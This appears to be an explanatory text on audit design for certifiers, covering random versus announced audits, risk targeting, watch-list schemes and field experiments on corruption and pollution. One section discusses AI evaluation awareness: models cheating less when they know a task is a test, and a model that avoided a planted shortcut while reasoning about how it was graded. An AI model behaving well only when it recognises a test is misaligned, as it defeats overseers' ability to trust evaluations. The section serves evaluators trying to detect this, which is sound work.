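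Jeremy Bentham, who wanted examiners to conceal their topics, also proposed combining inspection with chance. Bevan and Hood (2004), in *Targets, inspections, and transparency*, revived this proposal for the NHS and pointed out that the law already required unannounced visits to care homes. They would still announce some visits, because a known date can prompt an organisation to examine itself carefully. They also warn that managers who can't predict what inspectors will assess may become fatalistic and stop planning.

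### Four audits in twelve quarters

Suppose the certifier can audit a firm in only four of twelve quarters. If it publishes the dates, the firm can improve its system for those four quarters and tune it to the known questions in the other eight. With a gaming rent of 4 per quarter, the firm gains an extra 32. No fine can prevent this, because the audit rate in those eight quarters is zero.

Now suppose the certifier picks the four quarters at random from the twelve and keeps them secret. A firm that games in three quarters escapes detection only if all four audits fall in the other nine, which happens in 126 of the 495 possible selections, or about 25 per cent.

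| Quarters gamed | Chance of escaping every audit | Extra profit if it escapes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 4 |
| 2 | 42% | 8 |
| 3 | 25% | 12 |
| 4 | 14% | 16 |
| 6 | 3% | 24 |
| 8 | 0.2% | 32 |

Before any audit takes place, each quarter has a one-in-three chance of an audit, so a loss of 12 when caught is enough to deter gaming.

But a firm that knows the quota can work out when it is safe by counting its audits. After the fourth, it is safe until the twelve quarters end, which gives it 1.6 free quarters on average and at least three in one case out of four. A firm that reaches the ninth quarter without an audit knows that all four are still to come, and it can behave well until they are over. Rotation is even more predictable. If the certifier audits eight different firms each quarter until all forty have had a turn, a firm audited in the first quarter has four free quarters ahead of it.

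The certifier can avoid this by making a separate draw every quarter, with a one-in-three chance of an audit each time. The expected number of audits is still four, but past audits no longer help the firm predict the next one. A firm that games in three quarters now escapes slightly more often, 30 per cent of the time. The number of audits also varies between firms. Over twelve quarters, about 7 per cent would get seven or more, and just under 1 per cent would get none.

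A certifier with forty firms can keep its audit budget fixed and its choices unpredictable by drawing eight names at random from the full list each quarter. Every firm then has a 20 per cent chance of being audited in any quarter, even if it was audited the quarter before. On average, between one and two of the eight will be repeats from the previous quarter.

Firms have to believe this, but people may comply less after an audit. Alm, Cox and Sadiraj (2018) report a tax experiment in Colombia in *Audit State Dependent Taxpayer Compliance*, and conclude that fine rates should rise after an audit because under-reporting would otherwise increase. The certifier could also publicise cases in which it drew the same firm twice in a row.

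Secret audit dates can leak. Bevan and Hood (2006) note that a lottery can be completely open about its process without revealing the result in advance. The certifier could hold a public draw after each quarter ends, so that there is no result to leak beforehand, and then audit stored copies of the systems that the chosen firms had been running. Visits to premises are harder to keep secret because somebody has to plan them.

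### A simulated company that knows the dates

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated an auditor and a company over twelve reporting rounds. They modelled the timing on the six-monthly reports that European Union law requires from the largest online platforms. A true quantity between 0 and 1 drifts at random, and each round the company reports a value for it, based on either 1,000 cases or 100. In an audited round, the auditor sees the true value and flags the report if the gap between the two exceeds

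1.96 × √( m(1 − m)/n )

Here m is the reported value and n is the number of cases. When m is 0.5, the auditor tolerates a gap of 0.031 for 1,000 cases and 0.098 for 100.

A company that exaggerates by 0.05 can therefore avoid detection in two ways. It can exaggerate only in unaudited rounds, or it can base its report on so few cases that the auditor attributes the gap to chance. More frequent audits don't prevent the second, because with 100 cases an exaggeration of 0.05 would pass even if the auditor checked every round.

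Burnat and Davidson tried a separate remedy for each problem. Requiring a minimum sample of 500 cases exposed the company with weak evidence at its first audit, but the rule would also flag a company that honestly had few cases to report, and it did nothing about unaudited rounds. For those, they tried escalation, in which the auditor planned only two audits but checked every later round once it had seen a gap above 0.04. When a company always exaggerated on full evidence, escalation left four rounds unaudited, compared with eight under a fixed schedule of four audits. When the company relied on weak evidence, the auditor escalated but never flagged the report, because the gap stayed within the wider tolerance.

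A company that knew the planned audit dates defeated both remedies by reporting honestly on those dates. It never triggered escalation, so it could exaggerate in ten rounds, two more than under the fixed schedule. An auditor that relies on escalation therefore has to keep its initial audits unpredictable.

Burnat and Davidson then kept the dates of four randomly chosen audits private and ran the simulation 30 times. The last column of the table multiplies each exaggeration by the number of cases in the report and adds up the results for the unaudited rounds.

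| What the company does | Runs in which it is caught | Average rounds before detection | Misreporting in unaudited rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the dates and exaggerates in the other eight rounds | None | – | 400 |
| Doesn't know the dates and always exaggerates | All | 1.3 | 400 |
| Guesses four dates and exaggerates in the other eight rounds | All | 2.1 | 257 |

The perfect detection rate in the last row is expected, because a company that exaggerates in eight rounds escapes four random audits only once in 495 attempts. A company that exaggerated in only three rounds would still escape about a quarter of the time. The simulation has no penalties, and the company keeps misreporting after the auditor catches it, so the simulation measures only detection. Whether audits would deter a real company depends on what it would lose if caught.

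Repeated audits also create more chances for false alarms. If each audit has a 5 per cent chance of flagging an honest company, four audits have a 19 per cent chance of flagging it at least once. When Burnat and Davidson raised the threshold to allow for the number of audits, the false-alarm rate over the whole period stayed at or below 6.5 per cent. But the auditor then took an average of 4.2 rounds, instead of 2.7, to catch a company that chose the most flattering of five plausible estimates each round.

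### Air monitors on a six-day calendar

US air-quality monitoring is a real example of auditing on a known schedule. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on particulate matter, the fine particles and dust in outdoor air. If a county exceeds them, its factories face stricter rules and it may lose federal highway funding. Between 2001 and 2013, 42 per cent of the monitors that checked these limits ran only every sixth day, on dates the EPA published before the year began.

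Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings to compare monitored days with the five unmonitored days in each six-day cycle. Near 1,193 monitoring sites, the air contained 1.6 per cent more particulate pollution on unmonitored days. The gap is small, similar to the difference between weekdays and weekends, but few natural causes would follow a six-day cycle.

Several comparisons suggest that people were responding to the monitors. The gap did not appear at sites with daily monitoring, or around some 800 monitors that mostly followed the same calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. When a six-day monitor closed, the gap around it disappeared, mainly because pollution rose on the days it used to monitor.

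Most of the gaming happened where the air had recently been polluted. The gap was over 7 per cent when a county's pollution in the previous month had exceeded the annual standard, and close to zero when its air had recently been clean. Local governments seem to have played a part. They can issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy, and they were 10 per cent more likely to start one on a monitored day. But this increase amounts to only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings Zou examined, so it can't fully explain the gap. Large gaps were also more likely in places with many wood-product factories, which often have spare capacity and can cut production for a day.

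More frequent monitoring seems to help. At sites monitored every third day, the gap was under 0.3 per cent and not statistically significant, although Zou found a response at sites far from any daily monitor. Monitoring a site cost about $41,000 a year if done daily and $21,000 if done every sixth day, so switching the roughly 600 six-day sites to daily monitoring would have cost about an extra $12 million a year. Random dates would have needed fewer readings than daily monitoring, but the EPA chose a fixed cycle partly to avoid the administrative cost of a random one. Random dates might also have been hard to keep secret, because local agencies that want clean readings help monitor the air.

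An evaluator that can't hide its audit schedule can copy Zou's method and compare audited and unaudited periods using data that covers both. If customers' complaints about a firm fall every time an audit is due, the firm is probably preparing for the audits.

### Random selection and risk targeting

The certifier also has to decide whether to audit all firms at the same rate, concentrate on those that look risky now, or concentrate on those with a bad record. The best choice depends on whether it mainly wants to catch gaming or deter it.

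Suppose ten of the forty firms are gaming, and customers complain about ten firms, six of which are gaming. Eight random audits would reach two gaming firms on average, while eight audits of firms with complaints would reach about five. If the certifier wants to withdraw as many undeserved certificates as possible this quarter, it should audit the firms with complaints.

But the thirty firms without complaints would then face no audits, and any of them could game freely as long as its customers didn't complain. If every firm has the same rent and the same loss when caught, each needs the same audit rate, which uniform random selection provides. Risk targeting improves deterrence only if the riskier firms gain more from gaming or lose less when caught. A certifier could make eight random audits for deterrence and add a few in response to complaints.

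Once firms know how the certifier measures risk, they can game that measure too. Bevan and Hood (2006) give the example of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered his patients. Statistical monitoring of deaths, applied to old records, would have identified him in 1988. They argue that if he had known the thresholds at the time, he would probably have kept his numbers below them, while many innocent doctors would have come under suspicion. Random visits can pick up what such monitoring misses. Bevan and Hood cite research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, where inspectors get a useful tip-off from staff on almost every visit.

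Targeting also makes it harder to learn how common gaming is. Suppose the certifier audits five of the ten firms with complaints and three of the other thirty. It finds three gaming firms in the first group and one in the second. Each audited firm represents two firms in the first group and ten in the second, so the estimate is 6 + 10 = 16 gaming firms. If the gaming firm in the second group had been honest, the estimate would have been 6. If the certifier audited no firms in the second group, it would have no basis for an estimate there.

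Tax authorities have used random audits for this reason. From 1965 to 1988, the US Internal Revenue Service checked about 50,000 randomly selected returns line by line every three years, sampling different types of return at different rates. Alm and McKee consider the resulting estimates of evasion probably the most accurate available, although the audits missed some hidden income and most people who filed no return.

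Targeting audits by risk score can also be unfair, because honest firms lose time to audits when they resemble past offenders. Targeting can reinforce itself too. If the certifier audits mostly small firms, it will find most of its cases among them, and they will get high risk scores again in the next round. Auditing some firms of every type at random would reveal the mistake.

### Moving offenders to a stricter group

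Auditing firms based on their past record can achieve more compliance on a small budget because firms care about how often they will be audited in future. Winston Harrington proposed such a scheme in 1988 to explain why many firms obey environmental rules even though inspections are rare and fines are low. The scheme, as described in Friesen's *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (2001), divides firms into an ordinary group with few inspections and a target group with many. A firm caught breaking the rules moves to the target group and can return only after an inspection finds it complying.

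For the certifier, suppose that honesty costs a firm 4 a quarter more than gaming, and that the only penalty is losing the certificate, worth 10. Firms discount the future by 2.5 per cent a quarter. With one audit rate for everyone, the certifier needs 40 per cent, or 16 audits a quarter, and with only six audits it deters nobody. It could use those six as follows:

1. It audits 5 per cent of the ordinary group each quarter. A firm caught gaming keeps its certificate but goes on a watch list.
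2. It audits 25 per cent of the firms on the watch list. A firm caught gaming there loses its certificate for the quarter and stays on the list.
3. When an audit finds a firm on the watch list honest, the firm has a 20 per cent chance of returning to the ordinary group.

Firms on the watch list do better to be honest, even though honesty costs 4 a quarter and gaming costs only 25% × 10 = 2.5 on average. A firm that keeps gaming never gets off the list, and its total cost has a present value of 100. Honesty eventually returns a firm to the ordinary group, which lowers the total to about 96.

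Firms in the ordinary group do better by gaming the metric than by being honest. Over time, the ordinary group and the watch list each end up with about twenty firms. Each quarter, the certifier makes one audit in the ordinary group and five on the watch list. Half of all firms are honest at any time.

Greenberg's earlier scheme, in *Avoiding tax avoidance* (1984), adds a third group, which the authority always audits. With the same costs, the certifier could use these rates:

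| Group | Firms | Audit rate | If caught gaming | If found honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 24% | Warning, moves to B | Stays in A |
| B | 30 | 8% | Loses the certificate, moves to C | Moves to A |
| C | 0 | 100% | Loses the certificate, stays in C | Stays in C |

Firms in group B stay honest even though the certifier audits only 8 per cent of them. A firm that games there saves 4, but faces an expected loss of 0.8 this quarter and another 3.8 from the risk of permanent auditing. Group C is empty as long as nobody makes a mistake. Greenberg showed that if people care enough about the future, such a scheme can reduce evasion to any desired level within a given budget.

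Friesen improves on Harrington's scheme by moving firms to the watch list at random instead of waiting to catch them. The certifier then doesn't need to audit the ordinary group, and it takes a firm off the watch list after one clean audit. This doesn't work if honesty is very expensive or if the certifier wants nearly everyone to comply.

| Design | Audits a quarter | Firms honest at any time |
|---|---|---|
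| 15% rate for all forty firms | 6 | 0 |
| 40% rate for fifteen firms, none for the rest | 6 | 15 |
| Harrington's watch list | 6 | 20 |
| Friesen's random watch list | 4.2 | 20 |
| Greenberg's three groups | 4.8 | 30 |
| 40% rate for all forty firms | 16 | 40 |

The savings in all three schemes come from tolerating some gaming. Friesen notes that a two-group scheme has no advantage if the aim is full compliance, because the threat of the target group doesn't affect a firm that never breaks the rules. Partial compliance may be acceptable for pollution, where twenty clean factories are better than none. It works much less well for a certificate, because customers can't tell which of the forty certified firms comply. The certifier would do better to raise the penalty, because an extra fine of 10 would let it deter all forty firms with eight random audits.

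These schemes also depend on firms being patient. A firm on Harrington's watch list waits five years on average for release, and if it discounts the future by more than about 3 per cent a quarter, it will game the metric while on the list too.

Audits can also flag honest firms by mistake. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, point out that every firm in Greenberg's scheme would then eventually end up in group C, and the authority would have to audit everyone in every round. If 5 per cent of audits in group B were wrong, the certifier would put an honest firm under permanent auditing about once every two years. Letting firms leave group C would solve this but weaken the threat.

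Cason and Gangadharan tested Harrington's scheme on 114 students. In one version, compliance cost 200 a round, while violating in the strict group brought an expected fine of only 150. A student who looked ahead would still always comply in the strict group, for the chance to move to the lenient group, and would never comply once there. In practice, students complied 63 per cent of the time in the strict group and 11 per cent in the lenient one. The scheme changed behaviour less sharply than the theory predicts, so an evaluator should leave a margin instead of choosing rates that only just work in theory.

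The field evidence they cite is weaker, because researchers seldom know what uninspected firms are doing. A study of American paper mills found that regulators do inspect offenders more often for a quarter or two. A study of Canadian petroleum storage sites found that inspections only slightly deterred later violations.

When an audit finds cheating, auditing the offender's earlier periods can work better than auditing its later ones. Cason and Gangadharan describe a previous tax experiment in which people caught cheating were certain to be audited for either later or earlier years. Audits of later years worked less well, because people could cheat until they were caught and then report honestly until the extra audits ended. They couldn't avoid audits of earlier years that way. The certifier could also audit earlier quarters if it kept a copy of each firm's system every quarter.

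### Audits that the audited party can recognise

A secret schedule doesn't help if the audited party can detect an audit under way, as Volkswagen's emissions software did. The official tests followed a standard laboratory routine that differed from normal driving, so testing every car that way would still have missed the cheating.

Road tests exposed the cheating. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to diesel cars and drove them on American roads. One Volkswagen emitted nitrogen oxides at up to about 35 times the legal limit. In September 2015, the EPA told carmakers it might also test their cars under normal driving conditions. Since 2017, the European Union has required road tests for new models.

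Audits are also less effective when a firm can recognize some of them. If a firm notices half of all audits in time to behave well, the certifier has to audit it twice as often, just as it would if its auditors missed half of all gaming.

AI models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. This can greatly change how they behave. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated far less after peralice told it that a task was part of a benchmark.

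OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows why good results are hard to interpret when a model may recognize the test. In one test, OpenAI gave the model difficult hacking problems and planted a second solution in the test software, where a model could take it without solving the problem. Astra never tried to take it, although an earlier model, Sol, did most of the time. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a forum post, objects that the set-up was contrived and that Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of the attempts. The result could mean that Astra is more honest than Sol, or only that it is better at spotting a trap.

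The independent evaluator Apollo Research similarly concluded from its own tests of Astra that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", as quoted in Transformer, a publication that covers AI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the model, also acknowledges that observing no failures does not establish reliability.

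Measured rates of evaluation awareness may also be too low. Researchers usually count how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning. Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra mentioned tests much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra's true rate of awareness may be higher than measured because it puts less of its reasoning into words than earlier models did.

A model that recognises a test is not necessarily gaming it, because it may behave exactly as it would have anyway. If it cheats despite recognising the test, the evaluator learns that it cheats and that it would probably do so at least as often in real use, whereas the evaluator learns much less from a clean result.

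### Sampling from ordinary use

An evaluator can avoid the problem by auditing work that the system has already done. The certifier could grade a random sample of each firm's real customer service conversations. These contain no sign of a test, because they are chosen only after they end. Even if the system behaves well only because any conversation might be checked, it behaves well with every customer, which is what the certifier wants.

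Auditing real conversations requires complete and accurate records. A firm that stores its own logs could delete the bad conversations, so an outside party should hold a copy or record them as they happen. Customers must also agree to let strangers read their conversations, or the firm must remove personal details first. Grading takes more work than marking a test because real queries have no answer key.

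Sampling real use is also a poor way to find rare failures. If a system does something dangerous once in 10,000 conversations, a random sample of 1,000 has a 90 per cent chance of missing it, and the certifier would need to sample about 30,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. Evaluators therefore still need artificial tests of situations that are rare or too dangerous to wait for.

Developers can make those tests more realistic by building them from real work. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tried to forecast misbehaviour by simulating deployment on internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent. Such a simulation starts from requests that people made, but the evaluator has to imitate the files, websites and people that the model would deal with next. Any flaw in the imitation may reveal to the model that it is being tested.

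The certifier can check whether a system recognises tests by comparing its results on real and artificial versions of the same task. Suppose the system mishandles 6 per cent of refund queries drawn from real use but only 1 per cent of those in the test. Either the test is easier than real use or the system recognises it. If experts who don't know the source of each query rate the two sets as equally difficult, recognition is the more likely explanation. The certifier should then also distrust the system's good results on the dangerous cases that can only be tested artificially.

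## What random audits have achieved in practice

Governments have tested audits on village roads, town budgets, tax returns and factories, often choosing at random whom to audit. These field experiments show how people respond to audits when money is at stake, and some also measured conduct that the auditors did not check.

### The threat of an audit

In 2003, an Indonesian programme funded by a World Bank loan was giving villages about $8,800 each, usually to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. The grant more than doubled a typical village's budget. Officials could steal from it by billing for rocks that never arrived or for work that villagers had done for free. Government auditors normally checked about 4 per cent of the projects.

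Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 villages on Java that were about to start building. In 283 randomly chosen villages, officials learned before work began that auditors would certainly come and would read their findings at a public village meeting.

To measure theft without relying on the auditors, Olken sent engineers to dig ten small holes in each finished road and estimate how much material it contained. Surveyors collected local prices and wages. Missing spending is the difference between what a village said it had spent and what the road should have cost. Some material is lost even without theft, such as sand that blows off the truck, so the team also built four short test roads to estimate normal losses.

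About 27.7 per cent of road spending was missing in villages audited at the usual rate, compared with 19.2 per cent in villages that expected a guaranteed audit. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 0 to 17 percentage points, and one version of the analysis gives a fall of only about 5 points. Olken settles on about 8 points, or some $700 a village. The threat of an audit seems to account for most of the reduction, because villages that auditors visited during construction had no less missing spending than those still waiting for their first visit when the engineers came.

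Even so, nearly a fifth of the money went missing in villages with an audit rate of 100 per cent. Under the deterrence condition, that can happen only if audits often miss theft or the penalty is too small, and there were signs of both. Auditors reported problems in 90 per cent of villages, but most were procedural, such as a badly kept ledger or a missing receipt, and didn't prove theft. Prosecutions were rare, so officials mainly risked having to return money in public or losing an election. The audits had the largest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years, with missing spending falling to about 6 per cent.

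The possibility of an audit can be enough to change behaviour. From 2003 to 2015, Brazil's federal audit office chose municipalities by lottery and checked how they had spent federal money. *Audit risk and rent extraction* (Zamboni and Litschig, 2018) reports an experiment that temporarily raised the annual audit risk by about 20 percentage points. The share of audited resources involved in procurement corruption fell by about 10 percentage points, and the share of procurement processes with evidence of corruption fell by about 15 percentage points.

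Per point of audit risk, the 10-point fall in Brazil is about six times the effect in Java, where raising the risk by 96 points reduced missing spending by 8 points. The comparison is rough because the Brazilian figures come from what auditors found and the Javanese ones from what engineers found by digging. The first few points of audit risk may also deter more than the last few, as they did in the example of forty firms with different losses when caught.

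Danish tax data show that audits matter most for income that only the taxpayer reports. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment with more than 40,000 taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and deliberately did not audit the rest. The following year, it warned randomly chosen people in both groups of a possible audit. Evasion was close to zero on income reported by third parties such as employers, and substantial on self-reported income. The earlier audits and the warning letters affected only the self-reported income.

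The certifier could likewise get complaint figures from an independent ombudsman and save its audits for the figures that firms report about themselves.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A third party's report on a business is much less reliable if the third party depends on that business. In the Indian state of Gujarat, a 1996 court ruling required heavily polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Plants hired their own auditors and paid them an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit, although the visits and laboratory tests for a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

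Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed the system for a random half of 473 plants over two years:

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
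4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Engineers also repeated some readings at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 73 per cent of these plants were just inside the legal limit for airborne particles, at between 75 and 100 per cent of it. The engineers found only 19 per cent in that range and 59 per cent over the limit. The auditors' figures bunched in the same way as the ambulance trusts' response times, even though they came from an outside checker.

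Across all pollutants, the new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent but did not end them. Auditors still reported 39 per cent of plants as just inside the limit for airborne particles, while the engineers found 14 per cent there. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the gain didn't come just from recruiting more honest auditors.

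The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. Most of the improvement was in water pollution. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 and benefits of $7,300 per plant.

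The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The rise was small because the reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, apparently because accurate reports were a serious threat only to the worst polluters. According to its records, the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases when a plant was over the limit by less than half, but in more than 70 per cent of cases when a plant exceeded ten times the limit.

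The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, and each probably depends on the others. For instance, higher fees would achieve little if plants could still choose a lenient auditor. Some evidence supports two of the changes on their own. Auditors reported more pollution as soon as their pay depended on accuracy. Auditors whose work the engineers had recently checked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised they could be checked there too.

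The certifier would need similar safeguards if it used outside auditors. Suppose a firm has gamed the test and will lose 20 if its auditor reports it. The certifier rechecks 20 per cent of audits, and a recheck always reveals the truth. A false clean report would save the firm from that loss four times in five, so the firm would pay a bribe of up to 16 for one. The auditor would be exposed one time in five, so it would refuse a bribe of 16 only if it stood to lose more than 80 when exposed. If the certifier rechecked half of all audits, the firm would offer at most 10, and a potential loss of just over 20 would be enough to make the auditor refuse.

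Raising the fine on firms makes this problem worse, because a clean report becomes more valuable to them. If a firm stands to lose 40 instead of 20, and 20 per cent of audits are rechecked, exposure would have to cost the auditor more than 160 to deter bribery. Rare audits with harsh penalties therefore work only if auditors are very hard to bribe.

### Twice as many inspections, little more compliance

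The same four economists also tested more frequent inspections by Gujarat's own regulator, alongside the auditor reform. J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, summarises the experiment in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. Of 960 highly polluting plants, 481 were placed in a group with extra inspections. Each of these plants was due one inspection in the first quarter and had a 66 per cent chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year. The regulator could not choose which plants in the group got the extra visits.

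Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) report in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* that adding random inspections of industrial plants more than doubled the number of inspections but raised compliance only slightly. They attribute this to poor targeting, because the random inspections found fewer extreme violators than those the regulator chose. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year, while those it expected to pollute the most might get ten visits.

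| | Auditor experiment | Inspection experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 473 | 960 |
| Who did the checking | Private auditors | The regulator's staff |
| What the researchers randomised | Which plants got the new system, which auditor each of them got, and which readings engineers repeated | Which plants joined the group, and which of them got the extra visits |
| Main change | More honest reports | More than twice as many inspections |
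| Effect on compliance | Up 3 points, possibly by chance | Up slightly |
| Other main result | Less pollution from the dirtiest plants | Fewer extreme violators found per random visit |

Duflo and colleagues modeled how the regulator chose which plants to inspect and fitted the model to data from the experiment, to estimate how much its discretion helped. In their simulations, inspections that the regulator targeted reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That figure depends on the model, because no group of plants in the experiment got an equal number of extra inspections at the regulator's discretion.

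The results of the two experiments are more consistent than they seem. Neither experiment raised compliance much, and in both the outcome depended mainly on the dirtiest plants. The auditor reform exposed those plants to a regulator that was willing to punish them. Many of the random inspections went to plants with little to fear, because inspectors usually did little about small violations.

The argument for auditing every firm at the same rate assumed that all firms lose the same amount when caught, and it doesn't hold when their losses differ. Suppose the certifier punishes only flagrant gaming, so that ten of its forty firms would lose 20 if caught and the other thirty would lose 2. With a gaming rent of 4, no audit rate can deter the thirty. Deterring the ten takes a 20 per cent audit rate, which means two audits a quarter if the certifier can identify them and eight if it has to draw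 from all forty. The certifier could also punish smaller offences more heavily, so that random audits could deter the other thirty.

Discretionary inspections work better when the regulator has better information. Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator knew little about how much individual plants polluted, and estimate that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Honest audit reports can provide that information, so the auditor reform might well make discretionary inspections more effective. Discretion also leaves room for favouritism.

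### Where the misconduct moved

The auditors in Java inspected the accounts and the road but did not check who was hired. Relatives of village officials were 8 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the project in villages expecting an audit than in other villages. For relatives of the project's head, the difference was 14 points. These are large increases, since only about 30 per cent of households in the survey had such work.

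Olken leans towards reading the increased hiring of relatives as a substitute for theft, though officials worried about an audit might also hire relatives because they trust them to work hard. If trust were the reason, we would expect villagers with many social connections to gain jobs too, and there is no clear sign of that in the data. Officials' relatives were also more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs. The shift probably didn't cancel out the benefit of the audits, because relatives may still do useful work and unskilled labour made up only about a fifth of road spending.

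Monitoring by villagers also had uneven results. In some villages, Olken handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. Attendance rose by about 40 per cent, and missing labour spending fell by between 14 and 22 percentage points. But missing spending on materials, which cost far more than labour, did not fall, so total missing spending fell by at most 3 points, a drop that could be due to chance. Workers had a personal reason to demand their wages, while nobody in particular lost out when rock went missing. There is weak evidence that, in villages that also faced audits, officials moved their theft from wages to materials.

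The plants in Gujarat did discharge less pollution. The limits apply to the concentration of pollutants, so plants could have diluted their waste water instead, but its volume didn't change. Plants could also have avoided the new auditors by not filing a report, but about 70 per cent filed one each year under the new system, a similar share to the comparison group. The final survey also covered plants that hadn't filed. It measured only five water pollutants and three air pollutants, and would have missed any waste that plants disposed of in other ways.

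Zamboni and Litschig studied health services and cash benefits as well as procurement. They found no evidence that the higher audit risk changed what patients thought of their care or how well municipalities followed the eligibility rules for benefits. Corruption doesn't seem to have moved into these areas on a large scale, although a satisfaction survey could easily miss it. The audits don't seem to have made officials more careful in general either.

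Of these experiments, Olken's gives the clearest evidence of displacement, because he asked villagers about something the auditors never checked. The certifier could also track a few outcomes its audits don't cover, such as how long customers wait for a reply, and check whether they get worse when the audit rate rises.

### What happened after the audits

Brazil's lottery sometimes drew the same municipality twice, so researchers could see how it behaved after its first audit. According to *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?*, a summary by the Brazilian university IDP, the data cover 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, so 292 were repeat audits. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8 per cent in relative terms. For example, a municipality that would have misused 25 per cent of its money would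 misuse 23 per cent after an audit.

The 8 per cent is only part of what the lottery achieved. Municipalities that had not been audited also knew they could be drawn, and some of their officials presumably behaved better because of it. The comparison therefore measures only the additional effect of having been audited. Zamboni and Litschig's experiment is a better guide to the effect of the threat itself.

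This appears to conflict with the tax experiment in Colombia, which suggested that people under-report more after an audit unless fines rise. The results may differ because participants in an experiment know the fine from the start, whereas a mayor may not know how serious the consequences are until an audit happens. A past audit in Brazil made later legal action 20 per cent more likely. Avis and colleagues estimate that corruption fell mostly because officials became more afraid of consequences other than losing an election. If that is right, an audit that finds wrongdoing but leads to no punishment could make officials less afraid.

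In Gujarat, the plants were still cleaner about six months after their last audit, but the experiment covered only two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect could fade if the engineers who recheck the readings start colluding with the auditors. The regulator was convinced enough to issue guidelines in 2015 requiring the random assignment of auditors, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. But the policy's adoption isn't evidence that the reports stayed honest after the researchers left.

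Olken's engineers measured each road in the Javanese experiment before its final audit, so nobody knows whether the villages stole less from their next project.

### From roads and factories to test scores

These officials and plant managers were in a position much like that of the certifier's firms. They knew the rule, they had a reason to make the reported figures look good, and constant close checks everywhere were too expensive. Gujarat's audits are the most like a scoring system, because each plant's reading is a number with a legal threshold and the false readings clustered just below it. The case for assigning auditors at random and rechecking their work should therefore carry over well to tests and certificates.

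The size of the effects is much less likely to carry over. Most of these experiments studied theft, tax evasion or pollution, where the penalties included prosecution, electoral defeat and loss of electricity. A company that games a benchmark may risk only some embarrassment. If so, an audit rate that worked in Brazil could fail to deter gaming until the benchmark's organisers could impose a serious penalty.

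Auditors of roads and factories can also check their results against physical facts. An engineer, for example, can dig up a road and measure the gravel. The quality of customer service can't be measured physically, so an auditor of the certifier's firms has to use another test or a judge's opinion, either of which can be wrong or gamed in turn. A factory, unlike a finished road, can also improve its results while the auditor is there. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its cleaning equipment for the day. An AI model that recognises a test can similarly behave better while it is being tested.

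None of these experiments tested what happens when an evaluator reuses the same questions for many rounds. Each village in Olken's study built one road, and the plants in Gujarat went through two years of audits. The pollutants and limits there were public from the start, so there was no hidden test to learn. The results therefore don't show how audits interact with leakage.

An evaluator can fill some of these gaps by running an experiment. The certifier could randomly split its firms into two groups of twenty, announce an audit rate of 10 per cent for one and 30 per cent for the other, and separately test every firm on fresh questions, with no consequences for the score. If the higher rate deters tuning, the average gap between official and fresh scores should be smaller in that group. Sampling error alone gives the comparison a standard error of about 2 points. Tuning adds 10 points to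 a firm's official score, so the certifier would see a clear difference if the higher rate stopped most firms from tuning and the lower rate stopped few. It could easily miss the effect if the higher rate deterred only a few more firms, and would then need to repeat the comparison over several quarters.
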